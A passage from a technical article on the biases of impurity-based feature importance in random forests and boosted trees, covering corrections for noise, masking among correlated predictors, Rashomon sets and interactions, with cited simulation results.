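This is the theorem from the previous section applied to one example, and it requires the first split to be on Z. That happens here because the best single split on X removes only 2/π, or about 0.64, of the variance, compared with 1 for Z. The proof covers trees that all use the same full sample and consider both predictors at every node, so it does not exactly describe an ordinary random forest. Li and Melikechi's simulations with ordinary forests, which resample the observations, show the same bias.

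### How the bias grows with depth

Because every split adds credit, a deeper tree gives irrelevant predictors at least as much credit as a shallower version of the same tree. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, put a limit on how much. Let G be the sum of the scores of all irrelevant predictors in a tree grown on n observations of p predictors, with at least m observations in each leaf and at most d levels. Then, even for the tree that gives these predictors the most credit,

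$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le C\,\frac{d \,\log(np)}{m}$$

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Doubling the minimum leaf size halves the bound. The number of predictors matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. If the predictors are categorical with a limited number of categories, log(np) shrinks to log p, which fits the finding that continuous predictors absorb more noise.

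The theorem assumes that the irrelevant predictors are independent of each other and of the relevant ones, that the signal is bounded and the noise Gaussian, and that each tree uses a subsample instead of a bootstrap sample. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to log p/m for data with no signal, so a tighter proof could not remove the dependence on leaf size.

They suggest keeping more than about √n observations in each leaf, or counting only the splits in the upper half of a deep tree. With 10,000 observations, this means at least 100 observations per leaf, or counting splits only in roughly the first seven levels of a balanced tree. As the previous section showed, though, a tree that stops early can give a weak but relevant predictor a score of zero.

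Zhou and Hooker measured how tree depth affects the importance ranking of ten predictors with different numbers of values. Only the predictor with two values was informative. With a numerical outcome and trees of three levels, its average rank over 100 repetitions was 3.7. With ten levels, its average rank was 10.0, which is last place. Boosted trees are less affected, probably because they are usually shallow. In the HWR Berlin post, a boosted model of the Titanic data did not give high importance to the passenger ID or to an added column of random numbers.

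### Recomputing the score on held-out observations

Computing the fall in impurity at each split from the tree's out-of-bag observations doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues explain that impurity on each side of the split is again measured around the mean of the out-of-bag observations there, so the fall is still never negative and irrelevant predictors still gain importance.

The remedy works only if the held-out outcomes test the predictions that the tree made from its training data. Li and colleagues start from another way of writing the impurity score. As an observation passes down the tree, each split changes its predicted value. Let f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) be the sum of the changes at splits on predictor X<sub>j</sub> for observation i. With variance as the impurity measure, the score of X<sub>j</sub> in a tree is then

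$$\text{Imp}(X_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f_j(x_i)\, y_i$$

Their corrected score, MDI-oob, keeps the changes f<sub>j</sub> from the training data but takes the average over the out-of-bag observations.

Suppose a node holds four patients, two of them ill, and a cut on ID number happens to separate the ill from the healthy. The predicted probability of illness rises by 0.5 on one side and falls by 0.5 on the other. The score is the average product of this change and the outcome, coded 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. In the training data, all the ill patients are on the side where the prediction rose, so the score is 0.25, the full variance of the node. Among new patients, about half are ill on either side, because ID number is unrelated to illness. If the new patients divide evenly between the sides, the positive and negative products cancel and the score is about zero.

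For classification, Zhou and Hooker instead replace each squared class share p<sub>k</sub>² in the Gini index with the product of the class's shares in the training and held-out data. For regression, they add the change in held-out error to the change in training error, because an irrelevant split on average lowers training error by as much as it raises held-out error. They prove that a predictor's expected score is then zero if Y is independent of it in every region of the predictor space that a tree could create.

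In their test with ten predictors, this correction improved the informative predictor's average rank in the deep trees from 10.0 to 1.6. They also predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and added a column of random numbers to the predictors. The ordinary score ranked that column third, while its corrected score was close to zero. Loecher independently developed a similar correction that penalizes the gap between training and out-of-bag class shares. Two of his three versions gave the Titanic ID a score of practically zero.

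These corrections do not change the trees, so the model's predictions stay the same, but they require extra code and computing time. For 8,000 observations of 50 predictors, fitting a forest took Li and Melikechi 9 seconds with its ordinary scores and 184 seconds with Zhou and Hooker's correction.

### Subtracting the score of a shuffled copy

Another approach estimates the unearned credit and subtracts it. In 2008, Sandri and Zuccolotto proposed adding a shuffled copy of every predictor to the data. A copy has the same values as the original, and so the same number of cut points, but shuffling breaks its connection to Y. Any credit the copy receives is therefore unearned, and the original presumably receives about as much unearned credit on top of what it earns. The corrected score is the original's score minus the copy's. The method doubles the number of predictors, however, and Sandri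 and Zuccolotto averaged the results over as many as 300 repetitions.

Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, compare each predictor with a shuffled copy of itself within a single forest, without storing the copies. Their program shuffles the order of the observations once. At each node, it draws candidates from a list that contains every predictor twice, as the original and as the copy. For a copy, it looks up the values in the shuffled order. The program adds the fall in impurity to a predictor's score when the tree splits on the original and subtracts it when the tree splits on the copy.

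In simulations with a million repetitions and no informative predictors, the scores were symmetric around zero for every type of predictor. The method is also fast. Nembrini and colleagues computed the scores in 536 seconds on genetic data from 364 people with 380,157 markers, compared with 439 seconds for the ordinary score and nearly six hours for the permutation score.

Including copies that carry no information makes the model worse, because some of the splits use them. Nembrini and colleagues therefore recommend growing a separate forest for prediction. The scores then come from a different forest than the predictions do.

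### Testing for association before splitting

In conditional inference forests, which Strobl and colleagues recommend, the algorithm first tests at each node whether each candidate predictor is associated with Y and selects the one with the smallest p-value. It then searches for a cut point on that predictor only. The test takes the number of categories into account, so extra cut points no longer make a predictor more likely to be chosen. If no candidate passes the test, the node becomes a leaf.

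Strobl and colleagues found that trees designed to choose splits without favoring predictors with many categories still favored them when grown on bootstrap samples. Drawing observations with replacement duplicates some and omits others, which exaggerates small chance associations, especially for predictors with many categories. When each tree instead used 63.2% of the observations, drawn without replacement, the trees selected the five irrelevant predictors equally often.

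Switching to a conditional inference forest with subsampling can also improve predictions. When the binary predictor was informative, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, no model could have an error rate below 30%. The ordinary forest misclassified 40.3% of new observations, and the conditional inference forest misclassified 33.8%.

In *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026) tested the rankings on real data by fitting other models to the top-ranked predictors. Their version of the method came fourth among 17 on 22 classification data sets and third among 18 on eight regression data sets. They also proved that the test limits false positives at a node if no candidate predictor there is related to Y, but this guarantee does not cover a whole tree or forest.

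The main drawback is computing time, because the algorithm runs tests at every node. In Li and Melikechi's timings, it took 363 seconds on 1,000 observations of 50 predictors, while an ordinary forest took about one second. Milletich and colleagues found that stopping the tests early cuts fitting time by a factor of four to eight and hardly affects the results.

### Adding noise to categorical predictors

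Li and Melikechi propose a remedy that needs no new software. Before fitting the forest, the analyst codes the categories as whole numbers and adds a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to each value. A yes-or-no predictor then has as many distinct values as a continuous one, and a tree can still separate its two categories with one cut.

In the example Y = X + Z + ε, the tree still splits on Z first. But Z is no longer constant after that split, so the tree can keep splitting on Z's added random part, and Z's score includes its share of the importance that comes from fitting noise. Both normalised scores now converge to 1/2.

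Li and Melikechi tested this in 100 trials, each with 200 observations, 25 continuous predictors and 25 binary ones. Five predictors of each type affected Y, and the signal and the noise had equal variance. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen relevant predictor outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

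With independent predictors and linear effects, the ordinary forest had an AUC of 0.80. It often ranked all 25 continuous predictors, including the 20 irrelevant ones, above every binary one. A forest that always did this but ranked predictors correctly within each type would have an AUC of 0.75. Adding noise once before fitting raised the forest's AUC to 0.94, and drawing new noise for each tree raised it to 0.96. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.86 without added noise, and adding it made no clear difference.

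Doctors know that the stage of bladder cancer predicts survival. On data from 306 patients, the ordinary forest gave stage a median rank of 36 among 425 predictors, nearly all of them continuous molecular measurements. With added noise, the median rank of stage was 1.

Noise predictors do not seem to make the model systematically worse. Li and Melikechi compared prediction errors with and without them on 51 data sets, then set aside those on which the models were almost perfect anyway, leaving 33. The median ratio of the two errors was 1.00 for random forests and 0.99 for XGBoost. For random forests, the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.93 and 1.02, so results on a single data set can shift by several percent.

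Added noise spreads the importance that predictors gain from fitting noise more evenly, but does not remove it. Suppose the effect of X has variance 3, the effect of Z has variance 1, and the noise has variance 4. If splits on X and splits on Z each fit about half of the noise, the normalised scores are about 0.625 for X and 0.375 for Z, although their true shares of the signal are 0.75 and 0.25. An irrelevant predictor would also score above zero if splits on it fit some of the noise.

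### What the corrections achieve and what they miss

The table shows AUC values from two simulation studies. Li and colleagues used 1,000 observations, 50 predictors with 2 to 51 distinct values, fully grown trees and a very weak signal. Li and Melikechi's figures are for linear effects. In their correlated setting, each continuous predictor is correlated with one binary predictor.

| Score | Li and colleagues, classification | Li and colleagues, regression | Li and Melikechi, independent | Li and Melikechi, correlated |
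|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impurity score | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Fall in impurity, simply recomputed out of bag | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | – |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Shuffled copies (Nembrini and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Noise added once | – | – | 0.94 | 0.86 |
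| Noise added for each tree | – | – | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Values far below 0.5 mean that the ordinary score did worse than guessing, because the relevant predictors in that study were among those with the fewest distinct values. All the full corrections do better, but their ranking is less certain, since each study comes from the inventors of one of the methods. In the regression column even the best values are close to 0.5, because the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal and removing bias cannot recover information that the trees missed.

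A corrected score that is zero on average can still be far from zero in a single sample. Zhou and Hooker, Nembrini and colleagues, and Loecher report that the corrected scores of irrelevant predictors vary more when the predictor has many possible cut points. An ID number can therefore still rank near the top by chance, and growing more trees on the same data does not help if the chance pattern is in the data. Nembrini and colleagues use the negative scores, which can only be due to chance, to estimate how large a positive score chance can produce, and they calculate p-values from that estimate. This method requires many irrelevant predictors, as in genetic data.

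Correlation between predictors also remains a problem, which the next section discusses. Zhou and Hooker's guarantee does not cover an irrelevant predictor that is correlated with a relevant one, and Nembrini and colleagues warn that correlation may also affect their scores.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether relevant predictors rank above irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues leave open whether any of these scores ranks the relevant predictors reasonably among themselves.

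## Why can equally good forests rank the same predictors differently?

The corrections for noise help separate relevant predictors from irrelevant ones, but they do not determine how to rank relevant predictors that carry the same information, such as a person's income and rent. A tree can get the shared information by splitting on either one, and only the predictor it splits on gains impurity score. The choice can depend on small differences in the data, on the settings of the forest or on chance. Forests that predict equally well can therefore rank the same predictors very differently.

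### How one predictor masks another

Louppe and colleagues describe a case in which X<sub>1</sub> determines Y and X<sub>2</sub> is a slightly noisy copy of X<sub>1</sub>. For example, let Y be a fair coin toss, let X<sub>1</sub> always equal Y, and let X<sub>2</sub> equal Y 99% of the time. The entropy of Y is 1 bit. Knowing X<sub>1</sub> removes all of it, and knowing only X<sub>2</sub> removes 0.919 bits.

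If each tree picks its first predictor at random, half the trees start with X<sub>1</sub>, which then scores 1 bit, while X<sub>2</sub> scores 0. The other half start with X<sub>2</sub>, which then scores 0.919 bits, while X<sub>1</sub> scores the remaining 0.081. The average scores are 0.54 bits for X<sub>1</sub> and 0.46 for X<sub>2</sub>, which show that the two predictors are almost equally informative.

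Ordinary trees split each node on the best candidate predictor. If both predictors are candidates at every node, every tree splits on X<sub>1</sub> first, which removes all the impurity. X<sub>1</sub> scores 1 and X<sub>2</sub> scores 0, the same as an irrelevant predictor, even though X<sub>2</sub> alone would predict Y correctly 99% of the time. This effect, in which a slightly better predictor lowers the score of a similar one, is called masking.

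Adding an irrelevant predictor weakens the masking. Suppose the data include a third predictor that is unrelated to Y, and the forest still draws two candidates per split. One of the three possible pairs leaves out X<sub>1</sub>, so a third of the trees start with X<sub>2</sub>. The score of X<sub>2</sub> rises from 0 to 0.31, and the score of X<sub>1</sub> falls to 0.69. With many irrelevant predictors, the scores return to about 0.54 for X<sub>1</sub> and 0.46 for X<sub>2</sub>. The score of X<sub>2</sub> therefore depends on how many irrelevant predictors the analyst included.

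### The same data with different numbers of candidates

The seven-segment display from the second section is a larger example of the same effect. The table gives the scores that Louppe and colleagues computed as they raised the number of candidate predictors per split from one to seven while keeping the data the same.

| Segment | 1 candidate | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub>, top | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.327 | 0.304 | 0.306 |
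| X<sub>2</sub>, upper left | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.715 | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| X<sub>3</sub>, upper right | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.475 |
| X<sub>4</sub>, middle | 0.543 | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.414 | 0.412 |
| X<sub>5</sub>, lower left | 0.658 | 0.731 | 0.778 | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| X<sub>6</sub>, lower right | 0.221 | 0.140 | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| X<sub>7</sub>, bottom | 0.368 | 0.385 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.372 |

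The bottom segment overtakes the top one in importance when two candidate segments are drawn at each split, and the upper right segment overtakes the middle one when three are drawn. The middle segment ranks third with two candidates and fourth with all seven, although both forests identify every digit correctly.

When all seven segments are candidates at each split, every tree starts with the upper left or the lower left segment, because these two divide the ten digits most evenly, into six and four, and so remove the most entropy. The other segments' scores then depend only on the entropy they remove after that first split. On its own, the middle segment removes 0.88 bits of entropy and the upper right segment 0.72, but this advantage affects the scores only in trees that start with one of these two segments. Two trees in seven do so when the segment is chosen at random, and none do when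 the best of all seven is chosen.

### A sum that the data fix and a division that they do not

In both examples so far, a forest can avoid masking by choosing its splits at random. Scornet studied a regression model in which even this does not give correlated predictors scores that are comparable with those of the others:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \alpha X_3 + \varepsilon$$

All three predictors are uniform between 0 and 1, and X<sub>3</sub> is independent of the other two. Scornet makes X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> correlated by spreading the pairs (X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>) evenly over 2<sup>β</sup> small squares along the diagonal of the unit square. Their correlation is 1 − 4<sup>−β</sup>, which is 0 for β = 0, 0.75 for β = 1 and 0.999 for β = 5.

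When β = 5 and α = 1, the variance of X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> is about 0.333, the sum of the two separate variances (0.083 each) and twice the covariance (about 0.166). Scornet proves that in any sufficiently deep tree the scores of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> add up to this variance, and that the score of X<sub>3</sub> converges to 0.083. The result does not determine how much of the total goes to X<sub>1</sub> and how much to X<sub>2</sub>, and half of that total comes from the covariance, which belongs to neither predictor alone.

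Before the first split, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> can reduce the variance by the same amount, so a tree can start with either. If it cuts X<sub>1</sub> at 0.5, it also separates the low values of X<sub>2</sub> from the high ones. After five rounds of cuts on X<sub>1</sub>, the tree has separated all 32 squares, and X<sub>2</sub> varies by at most 1/32 within each one. Splits on X<sub>2</sub> can then reduce the variance by no more than 0.0001. A tree that makes these cuts on X<sub>2</sub> instead predicts just as well but ranks the two predictors in the opposite order. The table shows the population values for both trees as the correlation grows.

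| Correlation of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> | Combined score of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> | Score of X<sub>1</sub> if the tree uses X<sub>1</sub> first | Score of X<sub>1</sub> if the tree uses X<sub>2</sub> first | Score of X<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| 0.94 | 0.323 | 0.318 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.083 |

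Scornet therefore advises averaging over many shallow trees. But in a forest that treats X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> alike, each scores about 0.167, twice the score of X<sub>3</sub>, although all three predictors have the same coefficient. X<sub>3</sub> ranks second in each of the two trees but last in the forest.

Positive correlation also affects which predictor a tree splits on first. With independent predictors, a tree would split first on X<sub>3</sub> once the coefficient α of X<sub>3</sub> exceeded 1. Scornet shows that when X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are positively correlated, α must exceed 2, because a cut on X<sub>1</sub> also captures the effect of X<sub>2</sub>.

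Negative correlation has the opposite effect, because the covariance reduces the total. If the correlation is −0.75, the variance of X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> is only 0.042. A forest that divides this equally between them gives each a score of 0.021, a quarter of X<sub>3</sub>'s score. The same happens if the predictors are positively correlated and their coefficients have opposite signs. Two strong effects that usually cancel each other can therefore look unimportant.

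### When predictors without any effect rank first

All three predictors in Scornet's model affect Y, but correlation can also shift credit to predictors that have no effect. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated five normally distributed predictors and the outcome Y = X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + ε, where ε had variance 1. They grew forests on 1,000 observations with two candidate predictors per split and averaged the impurity scores over 1,000 runs.

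In an example from Fröhlich and colleagues, only X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> affect Y. These two predictors scored highest when all the predictors were independent, and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. But when Fröhlich and colleagues lowered only the correlation between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, to 0.5, X<sub>3</sub>, X<sub>4</sub> and X<sub>5</sub> all outranked them.

A greedy tree chooses X<sub>3</sub> over X<sub>1</sub> because X<sub>3</sub> has the higher covariance with Y. The covariance of X<sub>1</sub> with Y is its own variance plus its covariance with X<sub>2</sub>, or 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For X<sub>3</sub> it is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, because X<sub>3</sub> is correlated with both X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. On its own, X<sub>3</sub> accounts for 64% of the variance of Y and X<sub>1</sub> for 56%. When all correlations are 0.8, the covariance of X<sub>1</sub>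 with Y rises to 1.8 while that of X<sub>3</sub> stays at 1.6, so the tree chooses X<sub>1</sub>.

Fröhlich and colleagues propose changing how trees choose splits. At each node, their algorithm weights the observations separately for each candidate predictor, so that the candidate is no longer correlated with the other predictors. An observation's weight is the overall frequency of its value for the candidate, divided by that value's frequency among observations with the same values of the other predictors. The tree then splits on the candidate that gives the largest relative fall in weighted impurity.

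For example, let X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> be yes-or-no predictors that agree in 80% of observations, and let Y equal X<sub>1</sub>. The average of Y is 0.2 where X<sub>2</sub> is 0 and 0.8 where X<sub>2</sub> is 1, so X<sub>2</sub> looks useful. When X<sub>2</sub> is the candidate for a split, observations in which the two predictors agree get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and those in which they disagree get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. These weights give all four combinations of values the same total weight. The weighted average of Y is then 0.5 on both sides of the split, so the split adds nothing to the importance of X<sub>2</sub>.

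Uneven weights reduce the information in the data. In this example, 1,000 weighted observations carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones, so the effective sample size is about 640. The analyst sets a minimum for this number. A lower minimum removes more of the correlation but makes predictions slightly worse.

Fröhlich and colleagues tested the method on 100 predictors with the same outcome, X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> plus noise. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with X<sub>3</sub>. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores separated the two relevant predictors from the other 98 and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

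| Type of predictor | Observations | Ordinary forest | Forest with local weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |
| Discrete | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Discrete | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |

The value 0.417 corresponds to ranking X<sub>3</sub> ahead of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. The ordinary forest's ranking did not improve with ten times as much data, so the error does not come from a small sample. The two kinds of forest predicted new observations about equally well. With 5,000 observations and continuous predictors, the R-squared was 0.885 for the ordinary forest and 0.888 for the weighted one.

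Both forests ranked the predictors almost perfectly when Y depended on a single predictor or on predictors from separate correlated groups. The weighting therefore helps mainly when several relevant predictors are correlated with the same other predictor. It could not separate two predictors that are always equal, because it relies on observations in which they differ. So far the evidence consists of simulations by the method's inventors.

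### Many models with almost the same accuracy

Different kinds of model can also reach similar accuracy with different predictors. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the logarithm of house values from 150 characteristics in the American Housing Survey. On 41,808 held-out homes, a random forest explained 45.5% of the variance, boosted trees 43.8% and the lasso 43.3%. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

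Mullainathan and Spiess then divided all 51,808 homes at random into ten groups and fitted a lasso to each with the same penalty. The predictors with non-zero coefficients varied from group to group, and tuning could not explain this because the penalty was fixed. The lasso is not a tree method, but it also selects among correlated predictors. Mullainathan and Spiess also recommend adding redundant predictors, such as the census region alongside the state, because these can improve predictions, but this can make importance scores harder to interpret.

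In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) suggest reporting the range of importance values over all good models instead of one model's value. They count a model of a chosen type as good if its expected error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. They call the set of these models the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

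Model reliance, a measure related to the permutation score, is a model's error after scrambling a predictor's values, divided by its original error. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the predictor. The lowest and highest values for that predictor across a set of similarly accurate models form a range called model class reliance.

Suppose X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, and Y = X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + ε, where ε has variance 1. The table compares three linear models.

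| Model | Mean squared error | Reliance on X<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 2X<sub>1</sub> | 1.02 | 8.8 |
| 2X<sub>2</sub> | 1.02 | 1.0 |

If an analyst accepts a 2% larger error, reliance on X<sub>1</sub> could be anything from none to almost nine. Fisher and colleagues note that this wide range is correct, because a model can predict well using either predictor.

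They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They used the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to bound how much a model can rely on race and sex while still predicting the score fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

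In simulations with linear models, the confidence intervals from Fisher and colleagues' method were typically two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals. But they still covered the true reliance when the relationship was moderately curved, while the ordinary intervals began to fail.

Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear and kernel models, but computing it for more complex models was an open problem. Newer algorithms can estimate or approximate Rashomon sets for single decision trees, among other models, according to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026). *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) goes beyond the range by recording each good model's reliance on all predictors at once, which can reveal that models relying heavily on one predictor rely little on another. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows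 that importance values computed over a Rashomon set can be unstable, and uses bootstrap samples to stabilise them.

The range also depends on which predictors the data contain. Donnelly and colleagues, whose method also allows for unmeasured predictors, give an example from credit data. The share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance seemed important for predicting default when it was the only predictor, but the interval for its importance included zero after they added others. An external risk estimate remained important throughout.

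### Why boosted trees tend to pick a winner

Random forests and boosted trees divide credit differently among correlated predictors. *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) reports a common view that strong correlation is less of a problem for impurity scores in forests than in gradient boosting. After a boosted tree splits on X<sub>1</sub>, the next tree fits the residuals, which contain less of the information that X<sub>1</sub> shares with X<sub>2</sub>. Forests grow their trees independently, so each tree can split first on a different predictor.

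Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive how much boosting should favour the predictor it happens to use first. In their idealised model, that predictor's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of an equally good predictor whose correlation with it is ρ, which is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. Their XGBoost simulations at that correlation also favoured the first predictor, but by less, with a ratio of split counts of 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 2.5 for depth 10. For forests, they argue less formally that the ratio of scores approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

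Refitting a model can reverse a ranking. Caraker and colleagues trained boosted models on a breast cancer data set, changing only the random seed, which controls the sampling of observations and predictors. The order of two highly correlated predictors by SHAP score differed in 48% of the pairs of models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. The researchers also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

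Caraker and colleagues also prove that no ranking method can avoid the problem. Suppose one model relies more on X<sub>1</sub> and an equally good one relies more on X<sub>2</sub>. A ranking that stays the same for both models and puts one predictor above the other must contradict one of the models. The analyst therefore has to give up agreement with each model, stability across models, or a strict order for every pair. Caraker and colleagues give up the strict order by averaging the scores of many models and reporting ties between predictors that the average cannot separate. The proof does not depend on SHAP and applies equally to impurity scores.

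### Repeated fits and rank intervals

An analyst can measure some of this instability by fitting the model many times. Changing only the seed shows how much the ranking depends on the algorithm's random choices. Drawing a new bootstrap sample of the data for each fit also shows how much it depends on the sample. Changing the number of candidate predictors per split shows whether the ranking depends on that setting, as it did for the seven segments. The analyst can then report an interval of ranks for each predictor, such as the range that contains 90% of its ranks across the fits.

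Growing more trees reduces only the variation between seeds. If one of two nearly identical predictors happens to fit Y slightly better in this sample, it keeps that advantage in a forest of any size.

Caraker and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how many fitted models to average when comparing two predictors' scores. The analyst should average at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one fit to the next. If Δ is half of σ, this gives 11 models, and under a normal distribution the average then has about a 5% chance of showing the wrong order. If the two predictors are truly equivalent, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them, so the analyst should report a tie.

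Stability checks can also compare importance methods. *Local MDI+* (2025), which scores the importance of predictors for single observations, describes a test that uses five forests differing only in their seeds. For each observation, the test counts the different predictors that rank near the top in any of the five forests, and a lower count means the method is more stable.

A stable ranking can still be misleading. In Louppe and colleagues' example with two candidates, the noisy copy X<sub>2</sub> scores zero in every tree, so its rank never changes. In Fröhlich and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary forest's ranking was wrong on average, so averaging over more fits would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong order.

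### Scoring correlated predictors as a group

Importance is split among correlated predictors, so their combined score is often more informative than their separate scores. Suppose one predictor explains 50% of the variance of Y, and a second, independent one explains 20%. If the analyst adds four near-copies of the first, a forest that uses all five equally gives each a score of about 10%, and the second predictor moves to the top of the ranking. The five scores still add up to about 50%.

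Impurity scores are sums over splits, so the analyst can add up the scores within a group of predictors without refitting the model. Scornet's theorem on groups, described in the second section, justifies this if the groups are independent and do not interact with each other. In the model with X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub>, every sufficiently deep tree gives X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> a combined score of 0.333 and X<sub>3</sub> a score of 0.083.

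If the groups of predictors are correlated with each other, the division of importance between them is as arbitrary as it was between single predictors. In Fröhlich and colleagues' example, all five predictors are strongly correlated, so they form a single group, and you can't tell from its score that only two of them affect Y. Large groups also get more of the credit that trees give for fitting noise, so the analyst should add up corrected scores.

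A group score also cannot show which predictor in the group matters. To find out, the analyst needs observations in which the predictors differ, and these are scarce when the correlation is 0.999.

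## What does one number hide about direction, shape and interactions?

Even with independent predictors and unlimited data, an impurity score measures only how much variance the splits on a predictor removed. It does not show whether higher values of the predictor raise or lower the outcome, whether the effect levels off or reverses, or whether it depends on another predictor. The fitted trees contain some of this information, and several kinds of plot can recover it.

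### Three different effects with the same score

If X is uniform between 0 and 1, then X, −X and √15(X − 0.5)² all have variance 1/12, although the first rises with X, the second falls and the third is U-shaped. For the third, (X − 0.5)² has variance 1/80 − 1/144 = 1/180, and the factor √15 multiplies this by 15.

Suppose an outcome depends on three independent predictors in these three ways:

$$Y = X_1 - X_2 + \sqrt{15}\,(X_3 - 0.5)^2 + \varepsilon$$

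The model is additive, so by Scornet's theorem each score converges to 0.083, and each normalised score to one third. Y increases as X<sub>1</sub> rises, as X<sub>2</sub> falls and as X<sub>3</sub> moves away from the middle in either direction, but the three scores converge to the same value.

The sign disappears because the fall in variance at a split depends on the squared difference between the two group means:

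$$\Delta i(t) = \frac{N_L N_R}{N_t^2}\,\left(\bar{Y}_L - \bar{Y}_R\right)^2$$

Swapping the mean outcomes on the two sides of a split leaves their squared difference unchanged, so the score doesn't show whether the outcome rises or falls with the predictor. The score adds up these squared differences over all the splits, so it also doesn't show where along the predictor's range the outcome changed.

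Squaring also has an advantage, because the impurity score counts both the fall on the left of the U and the rise on the right. In a linear regression of Y on X<sub>3</sub>, the two cancel and the slope is zero. But a shallow tree can again give a relevant predictor a score of zero, here because of the shape of its effect. With unlimited data, the best single split on X<sub>3</sub>, at about 0.15 or 0.85, lowers the variance by only 0.026, compared with 0.063 for X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub>. A two-level tree for this model would therefore use only X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, even though the three effects have the same variance.

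### Exclusive-or: the later split earns everything

Interactions create a different problem, which is clearest in the exclusive-or function from the second section. There, A and B are two fair coin tosses coded 0 and 1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The variance of Y is 0.25.

If a tree splits on A first, the mean of Y is 0.5 on both sides, so this split does not reduce the variance. B then determines Y within each group, so the two splits on B remove all 0.25 of the variance and B receives all the importance.

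| Model | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on A first | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tree that splits on B first | 0.25 | 0 |
| Forest that uses both orders equally often | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Tree that requires a minimum gain at each split | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a common safeguard against fitting noise. In scikit-learn, the setting `min_impurity_decrease` blocks any split whose gain is too small. Here it blocks the first split, so the tree never reaches the useful second one. Boosting with single-split trees also can't represent the interaction, however many rounds it runs, because each tree uses only one predictor.

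The equal shares in the forest also depend on the exact balance of A and B. Suppose A is 1 in 60% of the observations and B is still balanced. The mean of Y is then 0.6 where B is 0 and 0.4 where B is 1, so a first split on B gains 0.01, while a first split on A gains nothing. With unlimited data and both predictors available at every node, every tree splits on B first and then on A. The scores are 0.24 for A and 0.01 for B, although swapping A and B would not change the rule that produces Y.

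### Two valid trees for a product

Exclusive-or is an extreme case, because neither predictor has any effect on average. Scornet analysed a milder interaction, in which Y is proportional to the product of d independent predictors, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$Y = 2^d \alpha\, X_1 X_2 \cdots X_d + \varepsilon$$

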